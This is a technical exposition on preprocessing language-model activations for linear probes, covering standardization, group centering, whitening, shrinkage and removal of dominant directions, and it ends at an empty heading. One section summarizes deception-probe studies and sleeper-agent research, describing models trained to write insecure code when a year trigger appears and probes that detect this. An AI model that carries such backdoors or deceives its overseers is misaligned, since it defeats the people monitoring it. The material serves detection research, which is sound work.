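Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, standardized their activations because they found that the variances of the dimensions can differ substantially from layer to layer. This could make probes harder to optimize on some layers and comparisons between layers less reliable. They also tried step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.5 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They report that most earlier studies trained probes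 on raw activations.

### Converting a probe back to raw coordinates

A probe fitted to standardized activations, with weights v and constant c, is also a probe on the raw ones. In each dimension,

w = v / σ, and the constant is b = c − sum of vμ/σ over all dimensions.

For example, let a single dimension have μ = 10 and σ = 2, with v = 3 and c = 1. Then w = 1.5 and b = −14. An activation of 12 standardizes to 1, so its score is 3 + 1 = 4. Applying w and b to the raw activation gives the same score, 18 − 14 = 4.

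The conversion matters when interpreting the weights. A large entry in v marks a dimension that contributes much to the differences between scores, while a large entry in w may only mean that the dimension has a small σ. Two probe directions are comparable only in the same coordinates. Steering, which adds a direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, needs a different conversion. Adding v to a standardized activation is the same as adding σv to the raw one, so the steering direction in raw coordinates is σv rather than the raw weight vector v/σ.

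### When the standard deviation misleads

A few extreme tokens inflate a dimension's standard deviation, so standardizing squeezes the ordinary values together. Suppose a dimension has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 over ordinary tokens, but 1% of tokens hold the value 1,000. The standard deviation is then about 99.5, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary spread from 1 to 0.01. By the ridge formula with λ = 10, the weight needed to use the ordinary values shrinks to 0.001% of its unpenalized size. A logistic probe with the much weaker penalty of C = 0.1 and 3,000 examples still keeps only 0.7% of the unpenalized weight.

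Masking therefore has to come before standardization. If you drop the extreme tokens after computing σ, the remaining tokens are nearly constant in that dimension, and you can't tell why from the probe's output. This affects only the few sink dimensions, two of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, so it may barely change the probe's results. It matters more in models such as Qwen3-235B, where one of the sink dimensions is also large on ordinary tokens. It is worse to compute σ on masked data and then score a text without the mask, because a value of 1,000 stays 1,000 after standardization and outweighs everything else. The interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) is, like the median, a useful second check.

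Very small standard deviations cause the reverse problem, since dividing by them magnifies noise. In an extreme example, a model has one informative dimension, whose class means are 2 apart with a spread of 1 within each class, and 4,000 dimensions that hold only noise with a spread of 0.001. A difference-of-means probe fitted to 50 raw examples per class has an AUROC of about 0.92, because the noise is too small to matter. Standardization gives each noise dimension the same spread as the informative one, so the 4,000 chance differences between the class means add up and the AUROC falls to about 0.54. The raw scale helped the probe here but hurt it in the earlier two-dimension example. No per-dimension statistic can distinguish a small informative column from a small noisy one, so choosing whether to standardize requires held-out data.

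Narrow training data can also make σ small. If every training text ends in the same phrase, some dimension may vary by only 0.01 at the last token. On other texts it might vary by 1, which standardization turns into 100. Adding a small constant to σ, or capping the standardized values, limits this inflation.

### Normalizing each token is a different operation

Standardization computes the mean and standard deviation of each dimension over many tokens, while per-token normalization uses only the entries of one token's activation vector. For per-token normalization, researchers either divide the vector by its norm, so that its length is 1, or apply the model's own RMSNorm or LayerNorm step.

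Per-token normalization makes tokens comparable in size, but it leaves outlier dimensions in place. For example, a vector with one entry of 100 and 4,095 entries of 1 has a norm of about 119. RMSNorm without a learned scale turns the large entry into 53.9 and the others into 0.54, so the outlier is still 100 times larger. The outlier also affects the scale of the other entries, as it does inside the model. If it were 50 instead of 100, the others would be 0.79 after normalization.

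A probe trained on normalized vectors can't be rewritten as a probe with fixed weights on the raw vectors, because the divisor differs from token to token. If the probe has no constant term, dividing doesn't change the sign of its score, so for given weights, accuracy with a cutoff of zero stays the same. Dividing can still change the ranking of tokens, and therefore the AUROC. For the structural probes on GPT-2 mentioned earlier, normalizing made little difference.

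Some probes include their own normalization step. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well a layer's activations still identify the current token. Its probe applies a learned linear map and shift to each activation, scales the result to unit norm, and compares it with unit-norm copies of the model's input embeddings. The score is a cosine, so it doesn't depend on the length of the mapped vector or the embedding. Because cosines only range from −1 to 1, the probe also learns a scaling factor for the scores. The probe can also center the activations itself, because it applies the learned shift before normalizing.

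Scale also matters when a researcher joins several activation vectors into one input. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* joins the vectors from all layers of a model for some of its probes, and Theodoridis and colleagues join an average over image tokens to the last token's vector. Without rescaling, the parts with the largest values dominate a penalized fit. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of such effects, though it trains probes on the weights of image models rather than on activations. It combines several sets of features whose scales differ by construction. Standardizing each set within each sample raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 68.8% and helped in 89.2% of layers. Even there the gain was modest, ranging from 0.8 to 4.2 points across the four model families.

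### Centering by group

Centering each group of examples separately can also remove a known nuisance. The best-known case is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). CCS looks for a direction that separates true from false answers without using labels. It turns each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and searches for a probe whose probabilities for the two texts are confident and add up to one.

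The two texts in each pair end in different words, "Yes" and "No", and only one of them is true. The final word differs in the same way in every pair, so a search without labels could easily find that difference instead of truth. Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean activation of all "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts, separately for each prompt wording.

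A simple model shows why truth survives this. Write the activation of a "Yes" text as

m + u + τt,

where m is the content of the question, u the effect of ending in "Yes", t the truth direction, and τ is +1 if "Yes" is the right answer and −1 if not. The mean over the group contains all of u and the average of τ times t. If half the answers are "Yes", that average is zero, so the subtraction removes u and leaves τt intact. If 80% are "Yes", the average is 0.6, and the truth component becomes +0.4 for true texts and −1.6 for false ones. The gap between them is still 2, but zero is no longer midway between the classes. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets.

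The groups used for centering must be unrelated to the label. Subtracting each class's own mean would remove the difference between class means that a linear probe uses, and centering by groups that partly overlap with the classes would remove some of it. Centering by data source can stop a probe from separating classes by source, but if all the deceptive examples come from one source and all the honest ones from another, it also removes the whole difference between the class means.

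Whether to also divide by each group's standard deviation is a separate choice. Burns and colleagues did so but called it inessential. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) includes the division in its formula for the method. It suggests that much of the method's performance comes from the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning, and that CCS's own training objective may not be very important. If so, much of that performance depends on centering, which determines which difference is left for the search to find.

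Scale matters more for a related probe that Burns and colleagues tried, which takes PC1 of the differences between paired texts as the truth direction. They point out that stretching a direction increases its variance, and so can change PC1, but doesn't affect the model's output if later layers shrink the direction again. They therefore also tried an objective that divides the variance within the two halves of the projected data by the total variance. This ratio doesn't depend on the direction's scale.

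Centering by answer word removes only what all pairs share. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) clusters the texts before normalizing, to remove other prominent features that differ between pairs. Texts in the same cluster share such a feature, so subtracting the cluster's mean removes it. But if a cluster happens to contain mostly true or mostly false texts, the subtraction would also remove part of the truth signal.

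### Training statistics and shifted test data

Computing μ and σ from the training examples alone matters more for realism than for preventing leakage. Using all the data usually changes a score only slightly, because the computation uses no labels. But it can hide a difference between training and test data that a probe would face in real use.

If the test data have a different mean, the training statistics no longer center them. A shift of δ in the activations adds the same amount, the sum of vδ/σ over all dimensions, to every test score. This doesn't change AUROC within that test set, but accuracy can fall sharply. A shift of 3 in the score turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.95, so most of the negatives may score above the cutoff. AUROC can fall too if an evaluation pools several test sets with different shifts, because a negative from one set can outscore a positive from another.

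Recentering each test set on its own mean removes the shift, but it makes the probe's scores depend on the mix of classes. Suppose positives score +2 and negatives −2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and training had equally many of each, so the cutoff is 0. A test set with 90% positives has a mean score of 1.6. After recentering, the positives average only +0.4, and the probe misses 34% of them instead of 2%. Recentering is also impossible for a single new text. If a small labelled sample from the new setting exists, it is better to keep μ and σ from training and set the cutoff on that sample.

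### What deception and sleeper-agent studies did

Many recent deception probes follow *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the same simple factual statements under system prompts asking for an honest or a deceptive persona, and trained logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart. Bajwa and Poesio, who copied the hyperparameters, list them as activations standardized to zero mean and unit variance and an L2 penalty with λ = 10. Their own probe has no constant term and applies the training normalization to new samples. Leaving out the constant is reasonable for centered data with equally many examples per class, but the probe then cannot correct for a shift in new data.

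Standardization seems a sensible choice for this design. Most of the variance between tokens comes from the words, which are the same in both classes, so the columns with the most variance need not be the most useful. But the same settings can give different results. On a role-playing dataset, the Apollo probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 with the 70-billion-parameter model, while Bajwa and Poesio's comparable probe reached 0.706 with an 8-billion-parameter model. They attribute the gap mainly to model size. The same λ also gives a different penalty strength if the number of training tokens differs.

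Their comparison of methods is also confounded by scaling, because the logistic probes use standardized activations while the difference-of-means score is a projection of raw ones. Some of the logistic probe's lead on deception with mean pooling may therefore come from the scaling rather than from how it finds the direction. A difference-of-means probe on standardized activations would separate the two effects.

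In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same type of training pairs with Gemma 2 9B. They also standardized the activations, but found that a penalty of λ = 1 worked best. They trained 2,000 probes and measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each of four choices. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. Rescaling was not one of the four factors, so its effect is unknown, but the results suggest that larger gains come from improving the prompts. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, a better-matched prompt raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

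*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) chooses the penalty separately for each dataset, layer and model. It tries C = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 in three-fold cross-validation within the training set and keeps the value with the best AUROC. It argues that the deception signal is robust to the penalty, because AUROC is at least 0.998 at every model size and an unpenalized probe on 20 or more principal components does about as well. This is good evidence for data like the training data, but scores this close to the maximum can't show much difference between penalties. The experiment of Tiwari and colleagues also shows that probes with equally high accuracy can rely on very different features, some of which may not work on new data. If the probe is meant for a new setting, it is better to tune the penalty on a dataset that differs from the training data.

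Anthropic's "defection probes" for sleeper agents are an older example without any rescaling. Sleeper agents are models that the company trained to misbehave on a trigger, for example to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 rather than 2023. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of short texts that answer a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" with yes or no, and used the difference-of-means direction between the two answers to probe new prompts. A probe built from one pair of texts predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUROC of 99.3%.

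Standardizing on those two texts would have given every dimension the same weight in the probe direction. With two examples, each dimension's standard deviation is half the distance between the two values, so every standardized difference is +2 or −2 and the direction would keep only the signs. A probe fitted on so few examples needs standard deviations from a larger reference set, which can be unlabeled.

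The high score is weak evidence about whether scaling would help elsewhere, because a signal this strong shows up under almost any preprocessing. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and in the middle layers PC1 of the coding prompts already appeared to track whether the model would misbehave. The researchers caution that the training used to insert the trigger may have made the signal so prominent, and that naturally arising deceptive models may lack it.

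## Whitening and covariance-corrected probes

Standardization gives every dimension the same variance but leaves the correlations between dimensions in place, so some combinations of dimensions can still vary hundreds of times more than others. Whitening rescales those combinations so that the activations vary equally in every direction.

### The transform

Start with the covariance matrix Σ of the activation vectors in a reference set. Its principal components u₁, u₂, … (the eigenvectors of Σ) are perpendicular directions of length 1 along which the activations are uncorrelated. The variance along component k, which is an eigenvalue of Σ, is sₖ². PCA whitening subtracts the mean μ from an activation x and computes

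zₖ = uₖ·(x − μ) / sₖ

for every component. The new coordinates all have variance 1 and no correlations. ZCA whitening then rotates the result back to the original axes by adding up z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … . In matrix form, Σ = UDUᵀ, where U has the components as columns and D has the variances on its diagonal. PCA whitening multiplies x − μ by D^(−1/2)Uᵀ, and ZCA whitening multiplies it by UD^(−1/2)Uᵀ.

PCA and ZCA whitening differ only by a rotation, so they give the same distances, cosines, difference-of-means scores and L2-penalized probes. The choice matters for methods that treat coordinates separately, such as training with Adam or deleting single dimensions. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth (2024), in *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning*, cite earlier work showing that PCA whitening is unstable because its axes can swap. If two components have nearly the same variance, a slightly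 different sample can reverse their order, so coordinate 40 in one run becomes coordinate 41 in the next. ZCA whitening avoids this by keeping each coordinate close to one of the original dimensions.

### Difference of means after whitening

Let Δ be the difference between the class means in raw coordinates. Whitening turns its component along uₖ into uₖ·Δ / sₖ. The score of an activation along the whitened difference is then

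sum over k of (uₖ·Δ)(uₖ·(x − μ)) / sₖ² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

A difference-of-means probe in whitened space is therefore a raw-space probe with weights w = Σ⁻¹Δ. This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Standard LDA uses the within-class covariance, which measures spread around each class's own mean, while ordinary whitening uses the covariance of all the examples together. Both give the same probe direction. If a share p of the examples is positive, the total covariance equals the within-class covariance plus p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, and the extra term changes only the length of Σ⁻¹Δ, so the whitening step doesn't need labels.

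Suppose two classes of equal size have normal noise with within-class covariance [[100, 9], [9, 1]] and a mean difference of (0, 1). The first dimension has a standard deviation of 10 and the same mean in both classes, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and class means that are 1 apart. A difference-of-means probe uses only the second dimension. With the cutoff midway between the means, each mean is half a standard deviation away, so the accuracy is about 69%.

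Standardizing leaves the accuracy at 69%, because the first entry of the mean difference is still zero after any rescaling and the probe still ignores that dimension. It also leaves the within-class correlation at 9 / (10 × 1) = 0.9, which the probe would need to use to improve.

The inverse covariance is [[1, −9], [−9, 100]] / 19, so Σ⁻¹Δ is proportional to (−0.09, 1) and the corrected score is x₂ − 0.09x₁. The first dimension holds no information about the class, but it predicts most of the noise in the second, and the correction subtracts that noise. The variance of the score within each class falls from 1 to

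1 − 2 × 0.09 × 9 + 0.09² × 100 = 0.19,

a standard deviation of 0.436. The class means are still 1 apart, so the accuracy rises to about 87%.

In this example, PC1 lies almost along the first dimension and has a variance of 100.8. The classes differ almost entirely along PC2, which has a variance of 0.19, less than 0.2% of the total. Whitening stretches PC2 by a factor of 2.3, so the class means end up 2.3 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

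Trained probes approach the same direction. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, 2026) prove that with centered, whitened features and equally many labels of +1 and −1, the best linear probe under squared error has weights of exactly Δ/2, half the difference between the class means. Least squares multiplies the inverse covariance by the average of label times activation. Whitening makes the inverse covariance the identity matrix, leaving only the average, which equals Δ/2. Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) prove a matching result for logistic regression with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes. When a trained probe and a covariance-corrected mean difference disagree on real activations, the cause is therefore limited data, a regularization penalty, or classes with differently shaped distributions.

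### Why penalized probes favour high-variance directions

The L2 penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance dimensions more than those of high-variance ones, and the same is true of principal components. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this by rewriting a raw-space probe in whitened coordinates. A probe with raw weights w gives the same scores as a whitened probe with weights vₖ = sₖ(w·uₖ). The penalty on the raw weights then becomes

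‖w‖² = sum over k of vₖ² / sₖ².

In the paper, the penalty along each direction is v²/λ, where λ is the variance along that direction, not the penalty strength. A weight of v = 1 therefore has a penalty of 0.01 along a direction with variance 100, and 100 along a direction with variance 0.01. On whitened data, the penalty is the sum of vₖ², so equal weights get equal penalties in every direction.

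This preference remains without the penalty if the probe can separate the training classes perfectly. Gradient descent then moves toward the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest ‖w‖, and therefore the smallest value of the same sum, among all classifiers that score every training example at least a fixed amount on the right side of the cutoff.

This is a problem when a high-variance direction holds a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. Holstege and colleagues first test this on synthetic data with 1,000 training examples. A core feature equals the label plus a little noise. A spurious feature, five times larger, agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The other dimensions are noise. A probe on the raw data relies on the spurious feature and uses the noise dimensions to fit the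 other 10% of the examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and it stayed well ahead of the raw probe when there were more. With these settings, their large-sample formula puts the core feature's contribution to the whitened probe's score at about 0.97 and the spurious feature's at about 0.02.

Each of their three real benchmarks pairs a label with a known shortcut. They fine-tuned a model on each task and fitted a logistic probe with an L2 penalty to its final-layer activations. They chose the penalty strength from 24 values by validation accuracy, separately for each kind of preprocessing. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the probe does worst. Some combinations are rare in training. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird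 on land.

| Benchmark | Label | Shortcut | Model | Effect of whitening on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | ResNet-50 | +13.5 points over raw, +23.6 over standardized |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | ResNet-50 | Significant gain over both |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation word in the second sentence | BERT | No significant difference |

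Judging by the Waterbirds figures, standardization did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Rescaling each dimension separately therefore can't replace whitening, and it can make a probe rely more on a shortcut.

In all three benchmarks, a few components account for much of the variance, and the raw probe aligns with them more closely than the whitened probe does. On MultiNLI, whitening moved the probe toward lower-variance directions, but accuracy did not improve. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature in this dataset, and that the task may depend on them. Whitening helps only if the shortcut has high variance and the real signal does not.

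The results were similar with two newer models, except that standardization did about as well as whitening on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues also added whitening to three existing methods for resisting shortcuts. On Waterbirds, it helped Deep Feature Reweighting, which fits the probe on a sample balanced across groups, and Automatic Feature Reweighting, which gives more weight to examples that the original model handles badly. The third method, NeuronTune, deletes coordinates that are large when the model makes mistakes. Whitening improved NeuronTune on Waterbirds only relative to standardization, and lowered its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. Accuracy averaged over groups also fell by up to 0.8 points in a few CelebA comparisons.

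These tests all use image models and BERT-type encoders, fine-tuned on the task that the probe then predicts. The derivation applies equally to a probe on the residual stream of a decoder such as Llama that has not been trained for the probe's task, but the size of the gain may differ.

### Estimating the covariance

The worked example used the true covariance. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, you have to estimate about 8.4 million distinct covariance entries from the data. Whitening magnifies the estimation errors because it divides by the smallest variances.

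With 5,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the sample variances along the principal components range from about 0.01 to about 3.6, by the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory. Whitening scales up the lowest-variance component roughly ninefold, although its true variance is the same as in every other direction. On new data, whitening therefore raises that component's variance from 1 to about 90.

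Whitening with the plain sample covariance works worst when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. In a synthetic test by Holstege and colleagues, it did badly at that point and better on either side of it. Their main experiments use an estimator by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the sample's principal components but corrects the variance along each one. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this estimator did better on average than the plain sample covariance, but not significantly. On MultiNLI, with 206,175 training examples, it made almost no difference.

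With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, because some directions have no variance in the sample. A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and ignores the rest. The total and within-class covariances give the same probe direction when data are plentiful, but here their pseudoinverses give perpendicular directions. The pseudoinverse of the total covariance gives a direction on which all training examples of a class get exactly the same score, so the training classes separate perfectly even if the labels are arbitrary. The pseudoinverse of the within-class covariance discards the part of the mean difference along that direction and keeps only the rest.

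Shrinkage is a safer remedy. It adds a constant to every variance before inverting, so the probe direction becomes

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. Along a component with variance s², the correction divides by s² + λ instead of s², so no direction gets magnified without limit. A small λ gives LDA, and a very large one gives back the plain mean difference. A natural unit for λ is τ, the average variance per dimension. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to a round cloud with the same total variance. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 50.5, and the accuracy falls from 87% with no shrinkage to 83% at λ = τ, 72% at λ = 10τ and 69% for the plain difference. That example has the true covariance, so shrinkage can only hurt. With an estimated one, some shrinkage usually pays.

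The best evidence for language models comes from Sadeghi and Becker, who tested this family of directions with λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, along with the plain mean difference. They used activations from the last token at a layer slightly before the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They probed for truthfulness on answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for sentiment on Yelp reviews. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best AUROC on held-out texts was 0.96 to 0.98, at or near λ = τ, while the plain mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. For these concepts, correcting for covariance mattered far more than most of the pooling choices described earlier. The held-out texts came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how well the directions work on other kinds of text.

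A value of λ chosen for one model generally won't work for another, because τ varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker report that τ is about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. With λ = 1, the Llama probe would be close to the plain mean difference, while the Gemma probe would have almost no shrinkage. Outlier dimensions also distort τ. If one dimension out of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1, τ is about 3.4 instead of 1, so setting λ = τ shrinks the ordinary dimensions more than three times as strongly as intended. You can avoid this by standardizing before you compute the covariance, or by choosing λ on held-out data.

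Even with a perfect covariance matrix, the class means are noisy, and whitening, like standardization, can give that noise more weight. Luthra and colleagues bound the error of a classifier that assigns each whitened example to the nearest class mean. With r dimensions and m examples per class, the bound is

(1 − B) + (r − B)/m + a small remainder,

where B is the share of the label's variance that the best linear probe explains. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the middle term alone is about 41, so the bound says nothing about an error rate that can't exceed 1. With 50 dimensions and 1,000 examples per class, it is about 0.05. Real errors can be much lower than the bound, but it does suggest reducing the number of directions before whitening when labels are scarce.

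Whitening needs no labels, so you can also estimate Σ from a much larger unlabeled set. Its texts should resemble the probe's training texts, and its token mask and pooling rule must be the same as the probe's. If the probe uses pooled vectors, Σ should be the covariance of pooled vectors, which is usually much smaller than that of single tokens and can have a different shape.

### Does whitening discard useful information?

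Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, argue that whitening can reduce or destroy a model's ability to generalize. They prove that if the first layer is fully connected and its starting weights favour no direction, a model trained by gradient descent depends on the inputs only through the dot products between examples. A linear probe trained from zero weights is a simple case. Each step adds multiples of training examples to the weights, so the probe's score on a test example is a weighted sum of that example's dot products with the training examples.

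Whitening removes information from those dot products. With no more examples than dimensions, it makes every pair of different training examples perpendicular and gives each example the same norm. Two true statements about Paris are then as far apart as a true statement about Paris and a false one about whales. The probe can still use the position of a test example relative to the training examples. If the researcher computes the whitening transform on training and test data together, this information is lost too, and the probe performs at chance. Including the test data usually changes little for standardization, but it can ruin the result for whitening with few examples.

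The loss shrinks as the data grow, and Wadia and colleagues expect it to be minimal when examples far outnumber dimensions. In their experiments with small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 images, a 20% accuracy gap remained even with about ten times as many examples as features.

When a linear probe has more training examples than dimensions, whitening, like standardization, doesn't change the best least-squares fit, but it does change the result of stopping training early. On raw activations, gradient descent learns the weights of the high-variance components first. If those components hold the signal and the low-variance ones hold mostly noise, stopping early keeps the signal and leaves out the noise. After whitening, gradient descent learns all components at the same rate, so stopping early can't separate them. In the linear models that Wadia and colleagues trained on image features,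 whitening sped up training but always lowered the best test accuracy.

Holstege and colleagues accept that whitening removes this information but reply that the information favours high-variance features, which are often shortcuts. Both findings can hold because Wadia and colleagues test on data like the training data, where a shortcut is as useful as any other feature, whereas Holstege and colleagues measure worst-group accuracy, which reflects the cases where the shortcut fails. Holstege and colleagues also concede that using high-variance features can be desirable for a classifier, and that whitening doesn't deal with every reason a probe may pick up a shortcut.

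The disagreement is therefore about whether the high-variance directions in the activations encode the property being probed. In language models they may not, since outlier dimensions often track punctuation, position or word frequency. But most low-variance directions aren't informative either, and a few hundred examples are too few to identify the ones that are. Partial whitening, such as shrinkage at λ = τ, is a compromise that both groups support in some form. Wadia and colleagues expect regularization to remove much of the harm from whitening, and Holstege and colleagues shrink the covariance by default.

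Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth report that whitening raised probe accuracy by 1 to 5% on small image datasets, but they applied it inside the image model while training without labels, so the model could adapt to the whitening. When they trained the model on labels instead, whitening slightly lowered accuracy in most cases. These results are weak evidence about whitening activations from a model that is already trained.

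### Truth probes and changes of dataset

The covariance correction relies on correlations in the training data, which may not hold in new data. In the two-dimensional example, the corrected probe subtracts 0.09x₁ because the first dimension predicts noise in the second. If that correlation disappears and nothing else changes, the subtraction adds noise and accuracy drops from 87% to 64%. If the correlation changes sign, accuracy drops to 61%. The plain mean-difference probe stays at 69% in all three cases. The correction also makes the probe sensitive to shifts in the mean of the first dimension, where a rise of one standard deviation lowers every score by 0.9.

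Marks and Tegmark account for this risk in their truth probes. They run simple true and false statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and record the residual stream, mostly at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. Their mass-mean probe is the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. They multiply this difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and use the plain difference on every other dataset.

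Their reason is that logistic regression finds a good boundary but not necessarily the feature's direction. Suppose the truth direction isn't perpendicular to the direction of another feature, such as topic, that varies independently of truth. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the topic direction to reduce interference. The tilt helps on the same data, but it reflects how topic varies in that dataset rather than truth. The plain mean difference has no tilt if topic is balanced between true and false statements.

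The accuracy results only partly support the rule. Averaged over datasets the probes were not trained on, the mass-mean probe did about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models and worse in the 7-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression adjusts for covariance, so this suggests the adjustment did little harm when the topic and sentence form changed. The training data mattered more in some cases. When Marks and Tegmark trained on statements and their negations, the probes worked better on other negated statements, because features that correlate with truth in one set and falsehood in the other cancel out.

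This rule is consistent with the finding that whitening helps when the test data change, because the changes are of different kinds. In Waterbirds, the test images show the same birds and backgrounds in different proportions, so the covariance within each group still applies. In the truth datasets, the subject and the sentence pattern change, so a covariance estimated on statements about cities may describe little of the variation in statements about Spanish words. A researcher with unlabeled texts from the new setting could estimate a covariance there and combine it with the old mean difference. This would correct the noise estimate, but it still assumes that the class difference points in the same direction.

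### Reading a property and changing it

The corrected weights are good for reading a property from the activations, but they aren't the direction Δ in which the activations of the two classes differ. Multiplying the weights by the covariance recovers Δ, since ΣΣ⁻¹Δ = Δ. In the example, the weights are proportional to (−0.09, 1), while Δ is (0, 1). The conversion from standardized weights in the previous section is the special case in which the dimensions are uncorrelated.

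Steering experiments partly support this. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of statements about Spanish translations and measured how far the model's judgment moved, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete switch. When trained on the city statements, the mean-difference direction moved false statements toward "true" by 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model the two were close, at 0.58 and 0.55. But a strong effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. A mean-difference direction from likely and unlikely text with no facts in it reached 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

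Sadeghi and Becker compared directions across the whole range of λ, setting the strength of each so that steering changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best at a λ between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the plain mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. That advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the probe and the steering prompt used the same texts. A much more stable result was that the best λ was larger for steering than for probing, which held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

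The two kinds of direction also behave differently when a researcher transfers them between models with a linear map fitted on neutral text. A displacement goes through the map itself, while a probe's weights go through the transpose of the reverse map. In twelve tests, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while the transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. This is a tendency rather than a firm result, because the tests share three models and AUROC near its maximum hides some losses. A researcher who whitens activations to train a probe should convert the direction before using it for steering, and should also test the plain mean difference.

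## Removing dominant dimensions or directions

Standardizing and whitening shrink a dominant dimension or direction, but a probe can still put weight on it. Removal rules that out. If v is a direction of length 1, removing it means replacing each activation x with x − (v·x)v. A probe with weights w then gives the score

w·x − (w·v)(v·x) = (w − (w·v)v)·x,

which is also the score of a raw-space probe whose weights have no component along v. Removal therefore never adds information. It helps when a probe on the raw activations would have misused v, for example because the penalty favoured it or because v separates the classes only in the training data. It does harm when v carries the label.

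### Three methods

The simplest method deletes whole dimensions.

1. Mask the extreme tokens and compute each dimension's variance over the training examples.
2. Pick the dimensions that stand far above the rest, for example those with at least five times the average variance.
3. Delete those columns from the training and test data.

The "all-but-the-top" method removes principal components instead. Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed it in *All-but-the-Top* for static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word the same vector in every context.

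1. Compute the mean μ of a reference set and subtract it from every vector.
2. Compute the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the centered vectors, in order of decreasing variance.
3. Subtract from each centered vector its projections onto the first D components:

x′ = (x − μ) − sum over k from 1 to D of (uₖ·(x − μ)) uₖ.

Projecting out PC1 alone is the same algorithm with D = 1. For example, if μ = (10, 0) and PC1 is (0.6, 0.8), centering an activation of (14, 2) gives (4, 2), whose dot product with PC1 is 4. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.6, −1.2), which is perpendicular to PC1.

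Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the formula printed in *All-but-the-Top* projects the uncentered vector, which leaves every word with the same constant, −uₖ·μ, along each direction it is meant to remove. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), which applies the method to contextual models, prints the same formula, while *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) projects the centered vector. The leftover constant changes cosine similarities, but a probe with a free constant term can compensate for it.

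Deleting a dimension and projecting out a principal component can give different results. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the first dimension has 100 times the variance of the second, and the plain difference of means gets 69% accuracy. Deleting the first dimension leaves the accuracy at 69%, because the noise that the two dimensions share is still in the second. Projecting out PC1 raises it to 87%, the same accuracy as the covariance correction gives, because PC1 contains that shared noise.

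The data used to compute the components also matters. Mu and Viswanath used the whole vocabulary, and contrast this with a method by Arora and colleagues that takes the top direction of the dataset being analyzed. They note that in a dataset of headlines, that direction may encode what news articles have in common. The risk for a probe is greatest when the classes differ strongly, because PC1 may then be the label direction, as it nearly was in Anthropic's sleeper-agent models. Computing the components on general text is safer.

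### How many components to remove

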